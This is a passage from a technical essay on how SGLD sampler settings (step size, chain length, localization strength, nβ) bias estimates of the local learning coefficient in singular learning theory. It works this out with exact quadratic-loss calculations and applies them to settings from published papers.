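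Dependence on the step size ε cannot be defended in the same way, because the equilibrium estimate does not contain ε. Two chains that sample the same localized posterior accurately should agree whatever their step sizes. If they differ by more than random error, at least one has not spread far enough or is taking steps that are too large. How much of the difference comes from limited spread depends on how quickly a chain moves along directions of different curvature.

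Cullen and colleagues also describe a correction that estimates the LLC at several values of nβ, fits a straight line to the results as a function of 1/log(nβ), and takes the intercept as the estimate of λ. This suits the multiplicity term, which shrinks as 1/log(nβ), but not the effect of the pull, which on a quadratic loss shrinks roughly as 1/(nβ) once the curvatures are well above the threshold. It also doesn't correct for an inaccurate chain.

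### A choice of scale or an error

Cai calls the localization radius a "scale index" and the chain length a "consistency control". Two researchers who choose different radii are studying neighbourhoods of different sizes, so their estimates may differ and both be right. If they differ only in chain length, they are estimating the same quantity, and a disagreement means at least one chain was too short. By this standard, the γ-dependence in the sweep is acceptable if researchers report γ with the estimate, but the dependence on step size is an error.

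Cai uses 100,000 steps and discards the first 30 percent, even for test losses with one or two variables. Published chains on neural networks are often a hundred times shorter, and the setting that limits their spread varies. The table compares the diffusion budget εT with 1/γ, the variance that the pull allows in an unconstrained direction. If the ratio of εT to 1/γ is far below 1, the step size and number of steps determine how far the weights move in that direction, whereas γ does if the ratio is well above 1. The calculation includes burn-in steps and assumes that each draw takes one step and that each listed step size follows the SGLD convention used so far.

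| Source and run | ε | Steps | γ | εT | 1/γ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, question 2, experiment 3 | 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Same, question 1, experiment 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 400 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
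| Cullen and colleagues, baseline | 10⁻⁴ | 700 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory*, question 2, experiments 1 and 2 | 10⁻³ | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Same, question 1, experiment 1 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 500 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 7.5 |

The ratio varies more than 10,000-fold across the table and 375-fold within a single paper. In the ResNet18 runs, setting γ = 1 has almost no effect on unconstrained weights, because the chain stops long before the pull matters. Doubling γ there would hardly change the spread, while doubling the number of steps would double the variance. In Cai's terms, the chain length now acts as the scale index. A low ratio means that the stated γ poorly describes the region the chain sampled, though it doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong.

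Using a different estimator may not avoid the problem. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) criticises existing methods for their bias and variance and for the need to tune β by hand. It proposes an estimator based on another of Watanabe's quantities, the empirical loss, and reports lower variance and mean squared error in numerical experiments. The new method removes the need to tune β, but it still takes its samples from a Markov chain, and the paper analyses the effect of sampling errors separately. If the chain has not spread through the posterior, a new formula will not add samples from the regions it missed.

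### How researchers arrive at their settings

The theory does not give a step size or a chain length, so researchers try values until the chain behaves well. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory* describes its tuning as necessary for numerical stability. Stability is a weak requirement because it rules out steps that are too large, but not steps so small that the chain barely moves.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is more explicit about what can go wrong. It applies the estimator to reinforcement learning agents, replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's return falls short of the best possible. If γ is small, nβ is high and the step size is small, the chain can spend much of its time at parameters better than w*, so the sampler is in effect training the model. If γ and nβ are both small and the step size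 is high, the agent soon performs like a generic policy. Regret then stops rising and carries little information about w*. If γ is large and nβ is small, regret stays so close to its value at w* that noise dominates the difference.

The paper settles on γ = 200, nβ = 1,000, a step size of 10⁻⁶ and five chains of 6,000 steps. The diffusion budget is 0.006 and the pull allows a variance of 0.005, so these chains have time to come fairly close to equilibrium even in unconstrained directions. This is an improvement over the ResNet18 runs, but the measurement is coarser because a direction now needs a curvature of 0.2 to contribute one quarter to the equilibrium estimate.

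Avoiding all three failures does not guarantee a correct estimate. Many combinations of settings may give a flat trace above the starting value, and the tuning procedure does not ensure that they give the same estimate. The sweep by Cullen and colleagues suggests that they might not. Reporting the estimate for all acceptable settings, instead of just one, would show how large this uncertainty is.

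The choice of step size can change even the sign of an estimate. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studied a small autoencoder whose weight vectors form polygons at its critical points. It concedes that getting the correct coefficient "can prove challenging". At critical points with low loss, the estimates were close to the theoretical values. At points with higher loss, a badly chosen step size let the chain move to a state of lower loss, which produced negative estimates. The main experiments still used one set of sampler settings, because nobody could predict which critical point a training run would visit.

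For a separate table of values, the paper chose a step size for each group of three critical points with similar loss. It ran ten chains of 10,000 steps at each point, with γ = 0.1, and discarded any chain in which more than 5 percent of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point itself. Discarding a chain that has moved to another region is reasonable, since λ describes only the region around w*. But the rule selects chains by their loss, which is also the quantity the estimator averages. It removes chains with unusually low losses and keeps those with unusually high ones, which pushes the average up by an amount that depends on the 5 percent threshold, another setting that does not appear in the definition of λ.

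## How far a short chain gets on a quadratic loss

On a quadratic loss, the expected chain reading after any number of steps has an exact formula, so we can calculate how much of the equilibrium estimate a given step size and chain length recover. The quadratic is an easy case for the sampler because there is no lower region nearby for the chain to fall into, and the true λ is half the number of directions with positive curvature. Settings that fall short here would need some special reason to succeed on a neural network. The solution below is an original calculation, not a published result, but each line can be checked by hand.

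### Solving the chain

Place w* at the origin and choose axes so that the excess loss is ½(h₁w₁² + … + h_d w_d²). SGLD adds equal noise in every direction, so rotating the axes changes nothing. With full gradients, the gradient in direction i is h_i w_i, and the update splits into d separate updates:

w_i(t+1) = w_i(t) − (ε/2) · (nβh_i + γ) · w_i(t) + √ε · η_i(t)

Let a_i = nβh_i + γ, the combined strength of the loss and the Gaussian pull in direction i. Each step multiplies the displacement by r_i = 1 − εa_i/2 and adds fresh noise of variance ε. The chain starts at w*, so the average displacement stays at zero, and the variance v_i follows

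v_i(t+1) = r_i² · v_i(t) + ε, with v_i(0) = 0

After t steps this has become a geometric sum:

v_i(t) = ε · (1 + r_i² + … + r_i^(2t−2)) = ε · (1 − r_i^(2t)) / (1 − r_i²)

The denominator 1 − r_i² equals εa_i − ε²a_i²/4, or εa_i · (1 − εa_i/4). Cancelling ε gives

v_i(t) = (1/a_i) · [1 − (1 − εa_i/2)^(2t)] / (1 − εa_i/4)

The average excess loss in direction i is ½h_i v_i(t), and the estimator multiplies it by nβ. Direction i therefore adds

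½ · (nβh_i/a_i) · [1 − (1 − εa_i/2)^(2t)] / (1 − εa_i/4)

to the expected reading at step t. Three factors move this away from the ½ that every direction of positive curvature adds to λ.

The fraction nβh_i/a_i is the shrinkage factor due to the Gaussian. It is close to 1 where nβh_i is much larger than γ and close to 0 where nβh_i is much smaller. This fraction alone gives the equilibrium estimate.

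The factor in square brackets accounts for unfinished relaxation. It starts at 0 and approaches 1 roughly as 1 − exp(−εa_i t), so a direction takes about 1/(εa_i) steps to get 63 percent of the way. Steep directions relax quickly. Only the pull limits a direction that the data do not constrain, so that direction needs about 1/(εγ) steps, which is 5 million at the ResNet18 settings of Lau and colleagues.

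The denominator 1 − εa_i/4 accounts for the inflation caused by the finite step size. The inflation matters only in steep directions, where the steps overshoot. If εa_i exceeds 4, the chain diverges.

The table shows the formula's results for single directions of different curvature, using the ResNet18 settings (nβ ≈ 4,600, ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1). The true contribution to λ is 0.5 in every row.

| Curvature h | At 3,000 steps | At 30,000 steps | Equilibrium estimate |
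|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.014 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

At 3,000 steps, the chain accurately measures the contributions of directions with curvatures between about 1 and 100. It misses most of the contribution from flatter directions, although the localized posterior at these settings would include almost all of it.

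### A soft count of directions

If the steps are small enough to ignore the inflation, each direction adds between 0 and 1/2 to the estimate. It adds nearly 1/2 if nβh is well above both γ and 1/(εT). The γ threshold applies even to a perfect sampler because it comes from the localized posterior, but the 1/(εT) threshold comes entirely from the run. When εT is much smaller than 1/γ, the threshold from the run is the higher of the two.

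The time limit depends on the step size ε and the step count T only through their product, so halving ε and doubling T leaves it unchanged. Halving ε for stability while keeping T fixed doubles the curvature that a direction needs in order to count.

How the reading grows with εT depends on the curvatures:

- If all curvatures are well above the limit, the reading stays the same.
- If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of εT adds the same amount. A sweep over step sizes at a fixed number of steps would then show a reading that rises in proportion to log ε, which is one possible source of the dependence that Cullen and colleagues measured.
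- If they are all well below the limit, doubling εT doubles the reading.

The last of these patterns has a simple formula. When εa_i t is small, the square bracket is close to εa_i t. The a_i cancels, and the direction adds ½ · nβ · h_i · εt. Summing over directions gives

reading ≈ ½ · nβ · εt · Tr(H)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*, and Tr(H), its trace, is the sum of the curvatures. The strength of the pull has dropped out. So has everything that distinguishes λ from ordinary sharpness: multiplying every curvature by a thousand also multiplies this reading by a thousand, until the directions start to relax.

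Lau and colleagues discuss the same expression in an appendix. Some measures of flatness add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the weights and record the average rise in loss, which is approximately ½σ²Tr(H). Lau and colleagues argue that such measures are questionable for neural networks because the posterior around w* is not Gaussian. But a chain that has barely moved produces nearly Gaussian samples with variance σ² = εt, so its estimate is the flatness measure they criticise, multiplied by nβ.

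The pure trace limit probably doesn't hold for a whole network, because a few steep directions relax within a handful of steps. A typical estimate would be half the number of relaxed directions plus ½ · nβ · εt times the sum of the remaining curvatures. The second term can be much larger than the first. For example, a hypothetical network with 1,000 directions of curvature 10 and 10 million directions of curvature 0.001 has a true λ of about 5 million. At the ResNet18 settings, its equilibrium estimate is about 4.1 million. The expected estimate after 3,000 steps is about 14,300, of which the steep directions contribute only 500. After 30,000 steps it is about 137,000.

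In this example the loss trace would still be climbing almost linearly when the run ended, so anyone following the advice on flat traces would reject the estimate. The error is harder to notice if the unrelaxed directions have contributed only a small part of the estimate so far.

### Published settings

Applying the formula to published runs requires knowing how each paper defines its step size. The update rule given earlier, with ε/2 on the gradient and noise of variance ε, is the one Lau and colleagues use. Timaeus, where two of Lau's co-authors work, documents the same rule for its *devinterp.optim* package. Normal Computing's *SGLD* sampler, in a different library, multiplies the gradient by the full ε and by default adds noise of variance 2ε at temperature 1. A step size of 10⁻⁵ there corresponds to 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the convention used here. If a paper does not state its convention, its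 εT is uncertain by a factor of two.

The factor nβ can introduce a larger discrepancy. According to the documentation for Timaeus' package, its sampling function computes the default nβ from the batch size rather than the number of training examples. For the ResNet18 runs, with batches of 2,048, this default would be about 270 instead of 4,600, so a direction would need about seventeen times the curvature to count.

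The next table gives two curvature limits for a range of published runs, calculated from their reported settings. The pull limit is γ/(nβ), and the time limit is 1/(nβεT), where T includes the burn-in steps. A direction's curvature must exceed both limits for the direction to count nearly in full, so only the larger limit matters.

| Run | nβ | εT | γεT | Pull limit on h | Time limit on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
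| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks, 1,000 weights | 8,700 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.023 |
| Same, 100,000 weights | 72,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |
| Same, 100 million weights | 72,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.014 |
| Same, ResNet18, 3,000 steps | 4,600 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.36 |
| Same, ResNet18 trained with a weight penalty | 4,600 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2.2 |
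| Same, digit classifier | 5,500 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Carroll and colleagues, in-context regression | 30 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.17 |
| *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory*, grokking models | 160 (assumed) | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Billa, smallest transformer | 1 (assumed) | 0.005 | 50 | 10,000 | 200 |

The time limit is higher than the pull limit in all the runs by Lau and colleagues listed here. For the deep linear networks with 100 million weights, an unconstrained weight spreads to a standard deviation of only about 0.03, and a curved direction needs h above about 0.014 to count, which is a thousand times the pull limit. In the ResNet18 chains, a direction needs h above 0.36. For the ResNet18 models trained with a penalty on large weights, Lau and colleagues used 2,000 steps at ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which raises the limit to 2.2. The two groups of ResNet18 estimates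 therefore count different sets of directions, although Lau and colleagues list γ = 1 for both.

If every curved direction of a deep linear network has curvature much greater than 0.014 and all the others are exactly flat, the chains for the largest networks still give the correct count. But a short chain gives no direct information about the directions it leaves out.

Among the runs by Lau and colleagues in the table, only the digit classifier has two limits that are close to each other. Its γ of 100 narrows the localized posterior to a standard deviation of 0.1, and the chain reaches about a third of the equilibrium variance in unconstrained directions.

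### Chains with a small nβ

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers of 2.65 million parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. They used LLC estimates to compare networks that had memorised a fixed set of rules with networks that had learned a general method. Each estimate used eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 discarded. With ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵, an unconstrained weight reaches a standard deviation of 0.45 over the 4,000 steps, much more than in the ResNet18 runs. But γ is only 0.01, so the weight's standard deviation under the localized posterior is 10. Because nβ is only 30, a direction still needs a curvature of about 0.17 to contribute much to the estimate.

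The printed update rule has the usual factor of ε/2 and noise of variance ε, but it halves γ inside the bracket and gives both the gradient and the localizing pull the wrong sign, so the chain would move uphill. These are probably misprints. Whether γ is 0.01 or 0.005 makes almost no difference here, because the chain is too short for the pull to have much effect.

Carroll and colleagues checked step-size dependence more carefully than most. They estimated the LLC over a grid of ε and nβ values for a sample of checkpoints, and looked for a range where the estimate did not depend on ε. Within that range they chose the largest nβ, to get close to n/log n, and then the largest ε, to keep chains short. On a quadratic loss, such a plateau means that few directions have curvatures in the band that the time limit crosses as ε changes. The plateau is good evidence against the pure trace regime, where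 the estimate would be proportional to ε, but it does not rule out a large group of much flatter directions whose combined contribution to the estimate is still small.

Carroll and colleagues also tested for drift with the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the average of the first tenth of the retained samples with the average of the last half, in units of the expected random error. Most of their chains fell far outside the acceptable range of −2 to 2. They disregarded this result because the test was detecting trends too small to matter in practice. Instead, they calculated the difference between the two averages as a percentage of the overall average. It was below 1 percent for 16 of the 25 checkpoints they examined and below 2 percent for 22.

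The two stretches being compared are centred near steps 2,575 and 3,625. If the curvatures continue evenly on a logarithmic scale down to the pull limit and beyond, then under the quadratic solution at these settings, a 1 percent upward drift between the stretches implies an equilibrium estimate about 17 percent above the reading, which would be tolerable for many purposes.

With a less favourable spectrum, the reading would be much further below the equilibrium estimate. Suppose that all the drift comes from a group of directions with curvatures at the pull limit, 0.0003. Their contribution grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it rises by about 32 percent between the two stretches. If the total drift is 1 percent, they supply about 3 percent of the reading. At equilibrium each of them would add about 300 times as much as it does now, which would make the equilibrium estimate around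 ten times the reading. There is no evidence that these transformers have such a spectrum, but the percentage test could not distinguish it from the milder one. The Geweke test does correctly detect that the chains are still drifting.

Comparing separate chains does not show whether they are near equilibrium either. Carroll and colleagues use the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. All eight chains start at w* and spread at the same rate, so on a quadratic loss they have the same expected loss at every step, whether or not they are near equilibrium.

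### Chains with a large γ

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tracks five geometric measures as small transformers learn tasks such as sorting and modular arithmetic, to see which measures change before a capability appears. Billa estimated the LLC only for the smallest network, which has 405,000 parameters. The SGLD chains ran for 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with β = 1.0, and Billa discarded the first 100 steps.

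These short chains have time to relax because γ is 10,000. A pull that strong holds every weight to a standard deviation of at most about 0.01, and a flat direction reaches most of that spread in about ten steps. Billa does not state the step-size convention, but a factor of two would not change this. The strong pull also shrinks the estimate, because a direction contributes most of its share only if nβh is above 10,000. Billa does not give n, which has no obvious value when the program generates training data as it goes.

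If β = 1.0 stands for the whole factor nβ, the Gaussian dominates in every direction measured. For modular arithmetic, Billa found that the largest curvature ranged from 200 to 1,600 during the first 2,000 training steps. A direction of curvature 200 would add 0.01 to the estimate, and one of curvature 1,600 would add 0.07, instead of ½ each. When nβh is far below γ in every direction, the equilibrium estimate becomes ½ · (nβ/γ) · Tr(H). A very strong pull therefore has the same effect as a very short chain, making the estimate proportional to the trace of the Hessian.

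If n is instead the 200 examples that Billa uses to calculate several other measures, a direction of curvature 50 would contribute half its full amount. The steepest directions would be close to instability, and the step size would inflate the contribution of a direction of curvature 1,600 almost sixfold. The published settings are therefore compatible with either an estimate far below the number of curved directions or one distorted by overshooting.

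Billa says the settings follow the recommendations of Lau and colleagues, but γ is a thousand times the upper end of the range they suggest for troublesome chains. Billa also checked stability by repeating the estimate five times at each of three checkpoints, and the standard deviation was less than 5 percent of the mean. On a quadratic loss, a large network will give estimates this repeatable at almost any stable settings. If K directions contribute equally, the loss of a single draw has a relative standard deviation of √(2/K), which is 5 percent at K = 800, and averaging over draws reduces it further.

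In one of Billa's comparisons, the estimated LLC peaked around training step 400 and then declined continuously, and Billa concludes that it shows no distinct event before a capability appears. That may be true of the estimate at γ = 10,000, but it is weak evidence about λ, because the estimate may have been mostly a smoothed measure of curvature, which Billa tracks separately through the largest Hessian eigenvalues.

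The small grokking models in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* are a better case. With γεT at 7.5, the chains reach more than 99.9 percent of the equilibrium variance even in unconstrained directions. The paper does not state nβ. If it is n/log n, or about 160, a direction needs a curvature of 0.03 to contribute half its full amount to the estimate. This limit comes from the localizing pull, not the length of the run. For these models, the chains' estimate should be close to the equilibrium estimate, apart from overshooting in steep directions. The chains can get this close because the networks are small enough to allow a step size 15,000 times the one used for ResNet18.

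### An exactly quadratic loss in practice

The solution applies directly to the same paper's polynomial regressors. Each predicts y from a single number x as a sum of powers of x with adjustable coefficients, so its squared error is exactly quadratic in the coefficients. Polynomials of degrees from 1 to 1,000 were each fitted to 500 samples, with x confined to intervals of different widths, and the chains ran for 2,000 steps at ε = 10⁻³ and γ = 1. The paper gives the expected λ for degree d as d/2, but the correct value is (d + 1)/2 because the constant term is also a coefficient.

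The estimates were lower than this for every interval, and they fell as the interval narrowed. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory* attributes the shortfall to singularities. It suggests that on a restricted interval, different coefficients can produce the same function, which would reduce λ.

This explanation cannot be right for polynomials of moderate degree. The difference between two distinct polynomials is a polynomial with no more zeros than its degree, so they cannot agree on a whole interval, however narrow. They also cannot agree on 500 distinct samples unless the degree is at least 500. Below degree 500, the loss has positive curvature in every direction and λ does not depend on the interval.

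The interval changes the curvatures. The table shows the six curvatures and the resulting estimates for a polynomial of degree 5, which has six coefficients and λ = 3. Here x is uniform on the interval, the loss is half the squared error, and nβ = 500/log 500, or about 80, so the pull limit is 0.012.

| Interval | Curvatures | Equilibrium estimate | Reading at 2,000 steps | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
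| −1 to 1 | 1.2, 0.53, 0.13, 0.033, 0.003, 0.0006 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.0, 0.085, 0.006, 0.0004, 0.00002, 0.000001 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3 |

The calculation reproduces both findings in a model with no singularities. The estimates are too low, and they drop further on the narrower interval. This happens because the localizing Gaussian shrinks the estimates when nβ is modest. The chain isn't the cause, since it agrees with the equilibrium estimate. For the flattest direction to contribute even half its full amount at γ = 1, nβ would have to be about 1,600 on the wider interval and 750,000 on the narrower one.

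The example matters beyond polynomials because researchers often interpret an estimate far below half the parameter count as a sign of degeneracy. Lau and colleagues, for example, report estimates of about 1,000 for their digit classifier, which has 1.9 million weights. Neural networks have exact degeneracies, so a low λ is plausible. But a loss with many small positive curvatures would also give a low estimate, so the estimate alone cannot distinguish degeneracy from small curvature.

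### Adding minibatch noise

The solution so far uses full gradients. Recall that minibatch noise has ε(nβ)²s²/(4b) times the variance of the injected noise, where s² is the variance of a single example's gradient along one direction and b is the batch size. The two are equal when

s² = 4b / (ε(nβ)²)

If the minibatch noise is independent from step to step and has the same variance everywhere near w*, the chain behaves as though the injected noise were larger by a constant factor. This multiplies the direction's contribution to the reading at every step by 1 + ε(nβ)²s²/(4b), and running the chain longer does not remove the error.

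The gradient variance at which the two noises match differs widely between published settings. It is about 7 for the digit classifier of Lau and colleagues, 19 for their deep linear networks with 100 million weights, and 1,900 for ResNet18. It is about 91,000 for the transformers of Carroll and colleagues, because their nβ is very low. Reducing nβ makes a chain much less sensitive to minibatch noise, because that noise's contribution to the variance scales with the square of nβ, but it raises both curvature limits.

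If a network reproduces the true distribution exactly, the variance of a single example's gradient along a direction equals the curvature h in that direction, a standard identity for losses of the form −log p. Minibatch noise then inflates the direction's contribution by a fraction ε(nβ)²h/(4b), which is nβ/b times the inflation from the step size. The ratio nβ/b is 2.3 for the ResNet18 settings. The direction of curvature 1,000 in the earlier table, which already adds 0.65 instead of 0.5, would add about 0.99 with minibatches of 2,048. For the largest deep linear networks, the ratio would be about 145.

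The problem does not arise for those networks because their labels are noiseless, like those of the small ReLU network in the MALA comparison. This makes s² zero at w*, so the identity for noisy data does not apply. ResNet18 is close to this case late in training, when its training loss reaches zero in most runs. Earlier checkpoints have larger single-example gradients, so at identical sampler settings, minibatch noise inflates their steep directions more than those of the finished network.

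## Flat directions, singular points and the meaning of a level loss trace

On a quadratic loss, a trace can look level too early only because some directions relax too slowly for the rise to show. Neural network losses are usually not quadratic far from w*, and often not quadratic even near it. They have valleys, crossings and ridges, which can produce a level trace in other ways. The reading is then sometimes far below λ and sometimes closer to λ than the equilibrium estimate is.

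### Three causes of a level trace

A trace is level for good if the chain has reached equilibrium, and a well-tuned chain then reads close to the equilibrium estimate.

A trace can also be level because the chain has settled in one part of the localized posterior and has not yet left it. The precise notion is a quasi-stationary distribution. Let D be a region around w*, and let τ be the first step at which the chain is outside D. A distribution ν on D is quasi-stationary if a chain that starts from ν still has the distribution ν at every later step, given that it has not left:

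P(w_t is in A | τ > t) = ν(A) for every t and every part A of D

A chain that starts from ν has the same probability of leaving D at each step, however long it has already stayed. ν is useful when the chain settles inside D much faster than it leaves. In that case, ν is nearly the localized posterior restricted to D, and the chain's estimate is close to the equilibrium estimate for D alone. Confining the estimate to D isn't necessarily a defect, because Watanabe's theorem requires a bounded neighbourhood, which the Gaussian pull does not supply.

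The remaining cause is drift too slow to see: the average loss is still changing, but by less than the noise in the trace.

A ridge between two valleys shows how long a quasi-stationary stretch can last. Suppose the loss along one direction has curvature 1 at the bottom of each valley and −1 at the top of the ridge, which is Δ higher. By Kramers' law, a standard approximation for escape over a barrier, the chain needs an average diffusion budget of about

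(4π/nβ) · exp(nβΔ)

to cross. With the ResNet18 settings of Lau and colleagues, the chain settles in its own valley after about 1,100 steps. It needs about 1.4 million steps to cross a ridge of height 0.001 and about 14 billion to cross one of height 0.003. A 3,000-step chain would almost certainly cross neither. But a large network may offer many exits, and their probabilities add up. With 10,000 independent ridges of height 0.001, the same chain would cross about 20 of them.

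The three causes can produce identical traces, and the usual practice of starting every chain at w* does little to distinguish them. Starting chains from widely separated points would help. At equilibrium all the chains have the same average loss, whereas chains stuck in different valleys can have different averages. Slow drift shows up only in a much longer run.

### What theory says about staying near a minimum

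Mathematicians know more about how long a chain stays near a minimum than about how accurately it samples there. Tzen, Liang and Raginsky (2018), in *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability*, studied the Langevin algorithm with full gradients around a non-degenerate minimum. They prove that, with high probability, either the chain is well away from the minimum at some point within a short initial period, or it is inside a small fixed neighbourhood of the minimum by the end of that period and stays there for a time that can be exponential in the number of weights, or both. An LLC chain starts deep inside the neighbourhood, so the initial period has length zero and the chain stays there from the start.

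The theorem's conditions exclude the networks of interest, although it seems to be the result the geometric reading needs. Every curvature at the minimum must exceed a positive constant, so the theorem does not apply if even one direction is flat. The gradient must also be Lipschitz everywhere, which is not true for deep linear networks.

The condition on temperature is also hard to meet. For the continuous-time version of the result, nβ must be at least about 43d/r², where d is the number of weights and r²/2 is roughly the excess loss at the edge of the neighbourhood. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, and the published runs use nβ = 4,600, so the excess loss at the edge would have to be at least about 50,000. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The constant in the proof may be larger than necessary, but a smaller one would not help much, because if all 11 million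 directions were curved and the loss were quadratic, the average excess loss at equilibrium would be d/(2nβ), or about 1,200.

Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only the chain's distance from the minimum. The LLC estimator depends on how the chain is distributed within that distance, which the theorem does not establish.

*A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Zhang, Liang and Charikar, 2018) studies how soon a chain with minibatch gradients first reaches a given set. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite the 2017 version of this local analysis. Its central quantity is the restricted Cheeger constant of a region V, which is the smallest ratio, over all subsets A of V, of the probability near the surface of A to the probability inside A. A small value means that some part of V is hard to leave. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to leave V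 is at most a polynomial in the problem's parameters, divided by the fourth power of the constant if the constant is below 1.

The constant is also stable. It changes by at most a factor of e^(2ν) when nβL changes by at most ν everywhere. A dip in the loss about 1/(nβ) deep therefore cannot trap the chain for long, because filling it in would change the constant by at most a factor of about e^2. For deep basins, however, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result that the time to leave a basin of depth h grows at least exponentially in nβh.

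Together these results give a rough scale for ridge height, 1/(nβ), which is about 0.0002 for the ResNet18 runs. A chain is held by ridges many times higher than this but not by much lower ones. A polynomial number of steps can still be far more than 3,000, though. The proof also requires a bounded parameter space, a bounded and smooth loss, sufficiently small steps, and a rule that rejects moves out of the space, which standard LLC chains lack. Neither paper shows that a short chain samples a flat valley correctly, since no ridge stops it there and the main limit is how far it has had time to diffuse.

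### Flat directions that do no harm

A chain can leave most of a flat direction unexplored and still give the right answer. If the weights split into two groups, u and v, and the loss on every training example depends only on u, then the localized posterior is the product of a density in u and a Gaussian in v. The SGLD updates of u don't depend on v either, so the v directions add nothing to λ, the equilibrium estimate or the chain reading. The chain may need millions of steps to spread through them, but the trace can be level and the reading correct long before that.

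Networks do have directions like this, and Hitchcock and Hoogland list several. If a ReLU unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. Its incoming weights can also change, but only until they activate the unit. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. The difference between those outgoing weights is therefore free, but only while the incoming weights remain equal.

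Steepness can also vary along a valley without causing an error. Suppose the loss is ½h(v)u², so the valley floor u = 0 is exactly flat and the curvature across it is h(v). At equilibrium, u contributes close to ½ to the estimate wherever nβh(v) is much larger than γ, whether h(v) is 1 or 1,000. The estimate can go wrong if the valley becomes so wide somewhere that u is no longer constrained, or if the loss along the floor rises or falls. This happens when a short chain misses such a change within the neighbourhood of w*, or when an exact sampler includes one from outside it.

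The next two examples show one error of each kind. Both are original, unpublished calculations that use nβ = 72,382, the standard value for a million training examples.

### A crossing that a short chain misses

The two-weight linear network discussed earlier has the loss x²y², which is zero along both axes. At the origin, where the axes cross, λ = ½ and the multiplicity is 2.

To find the equilibrium estimate, hold y fixed. The loss is then quadratic in x with curvature 2y², so x has variance 1/(2nβy² + γ). Averaging over x gives

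average of nβx²y² at a given y = nβy²/(2nβy² + γ)

density of y ∝ exp(−γy²/2) / √(2nβy² + γ)

The total mass of the localized posterior, before normalisation, has a closed form:

Z = √(π/nβ) · e^z · K₀(z), with z = γ²/(8nβ)

Here K₀ is a modified Bessel function, one of a family of standard tabulated functions. The equilibrium estimate is −nβ times the derivative of log Z with respect to nβ. Since the derivative of K₀ is −K₁, this comes to

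½ + z − z · K₁(z)/K₀(z)

For small z, the estimate is close to ½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577), so it approaches ½ only logarithmically, as expected for a multiplicity of 2. It is about 0.43 at γ = 1, 0.39 at γ = 10 and 0.28 at γ = 100.

A short chain's estimate falls much further below the true λ. At the origin the gradient and all the curvatures are zero, so the chain at first diffuses almost freely. After t steps each weight has variance εt, the expected loss is about (εt)², and the estimate is about nβ(εt)². With a diffusion budget εt of 0.001, as in the largest linear networks of Lau and colleagues, this gives 0.07. Including the restoring force of the loss lowers the estimate to about 0.06, which is about an eighth of the true λ.

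At first the reading grows with the square of the budget, whereas on a quadratic loss it grows in proportion to the budget. The effect is stronger in deeper products. For (w₁w₂…w_N)², λ is still ½ at the origin, but the first readings are about nβ(εt)^N, which is less than 0.0001 for three weights and a budget of 0.001. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD underestimates λ at the most degenerate points of deep linear networks, which is consistent with this calculation but doesn't prove that this effect is the cause.

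The trace of this short chain would visibly rise, but the problem is harder to see in a much longer run. Once the chain has moved out into the arms of the cross, its distribution along them is close to that of a localized posterior with 1/(εt) in place of γ, as long as εt is well below 1/γ. The reading is then roughly 0.3 at a budget εt of 0.01 and roughly 0.4 at a budget of 0.1. At a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸, a budget of 0.1 takes 5 million steps, and another 5 million would raise the reading by only about 4 percent. The trace on this singular loss therefore looks level while the chain is still drifting slowly. The reading is below the equilibrium estimate, which is itself below λ.

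Missing a very flat direction does not always cause an error this large. In an appendix, Lau and colleagues construct a model whose single weight w mixes two functions in the proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. If the second function is the true one, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16. A chain that spreads by only 0.03 never reaches the part where the loss rises, so its estimate is almost zero, but the error is at most 1/16. A crossing looks just as flat at its centre, but missing it causes a larger error because it contributes ½ to λ.

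### A wide region that a short chain avoids

In the earlier example, the loss is x²y⁴ and w* is at (0, 1). A valley leads from w*, where λ = ½, to the origin, a more degenerate point where λ = ¼.

The same calculation applies, except that the curvature across the valley is now 2y⁴ and the pull is centred on y = 1:

average of nβx²y⁴ at a given y = nβy⁴/(2nβy⁴ + γ)

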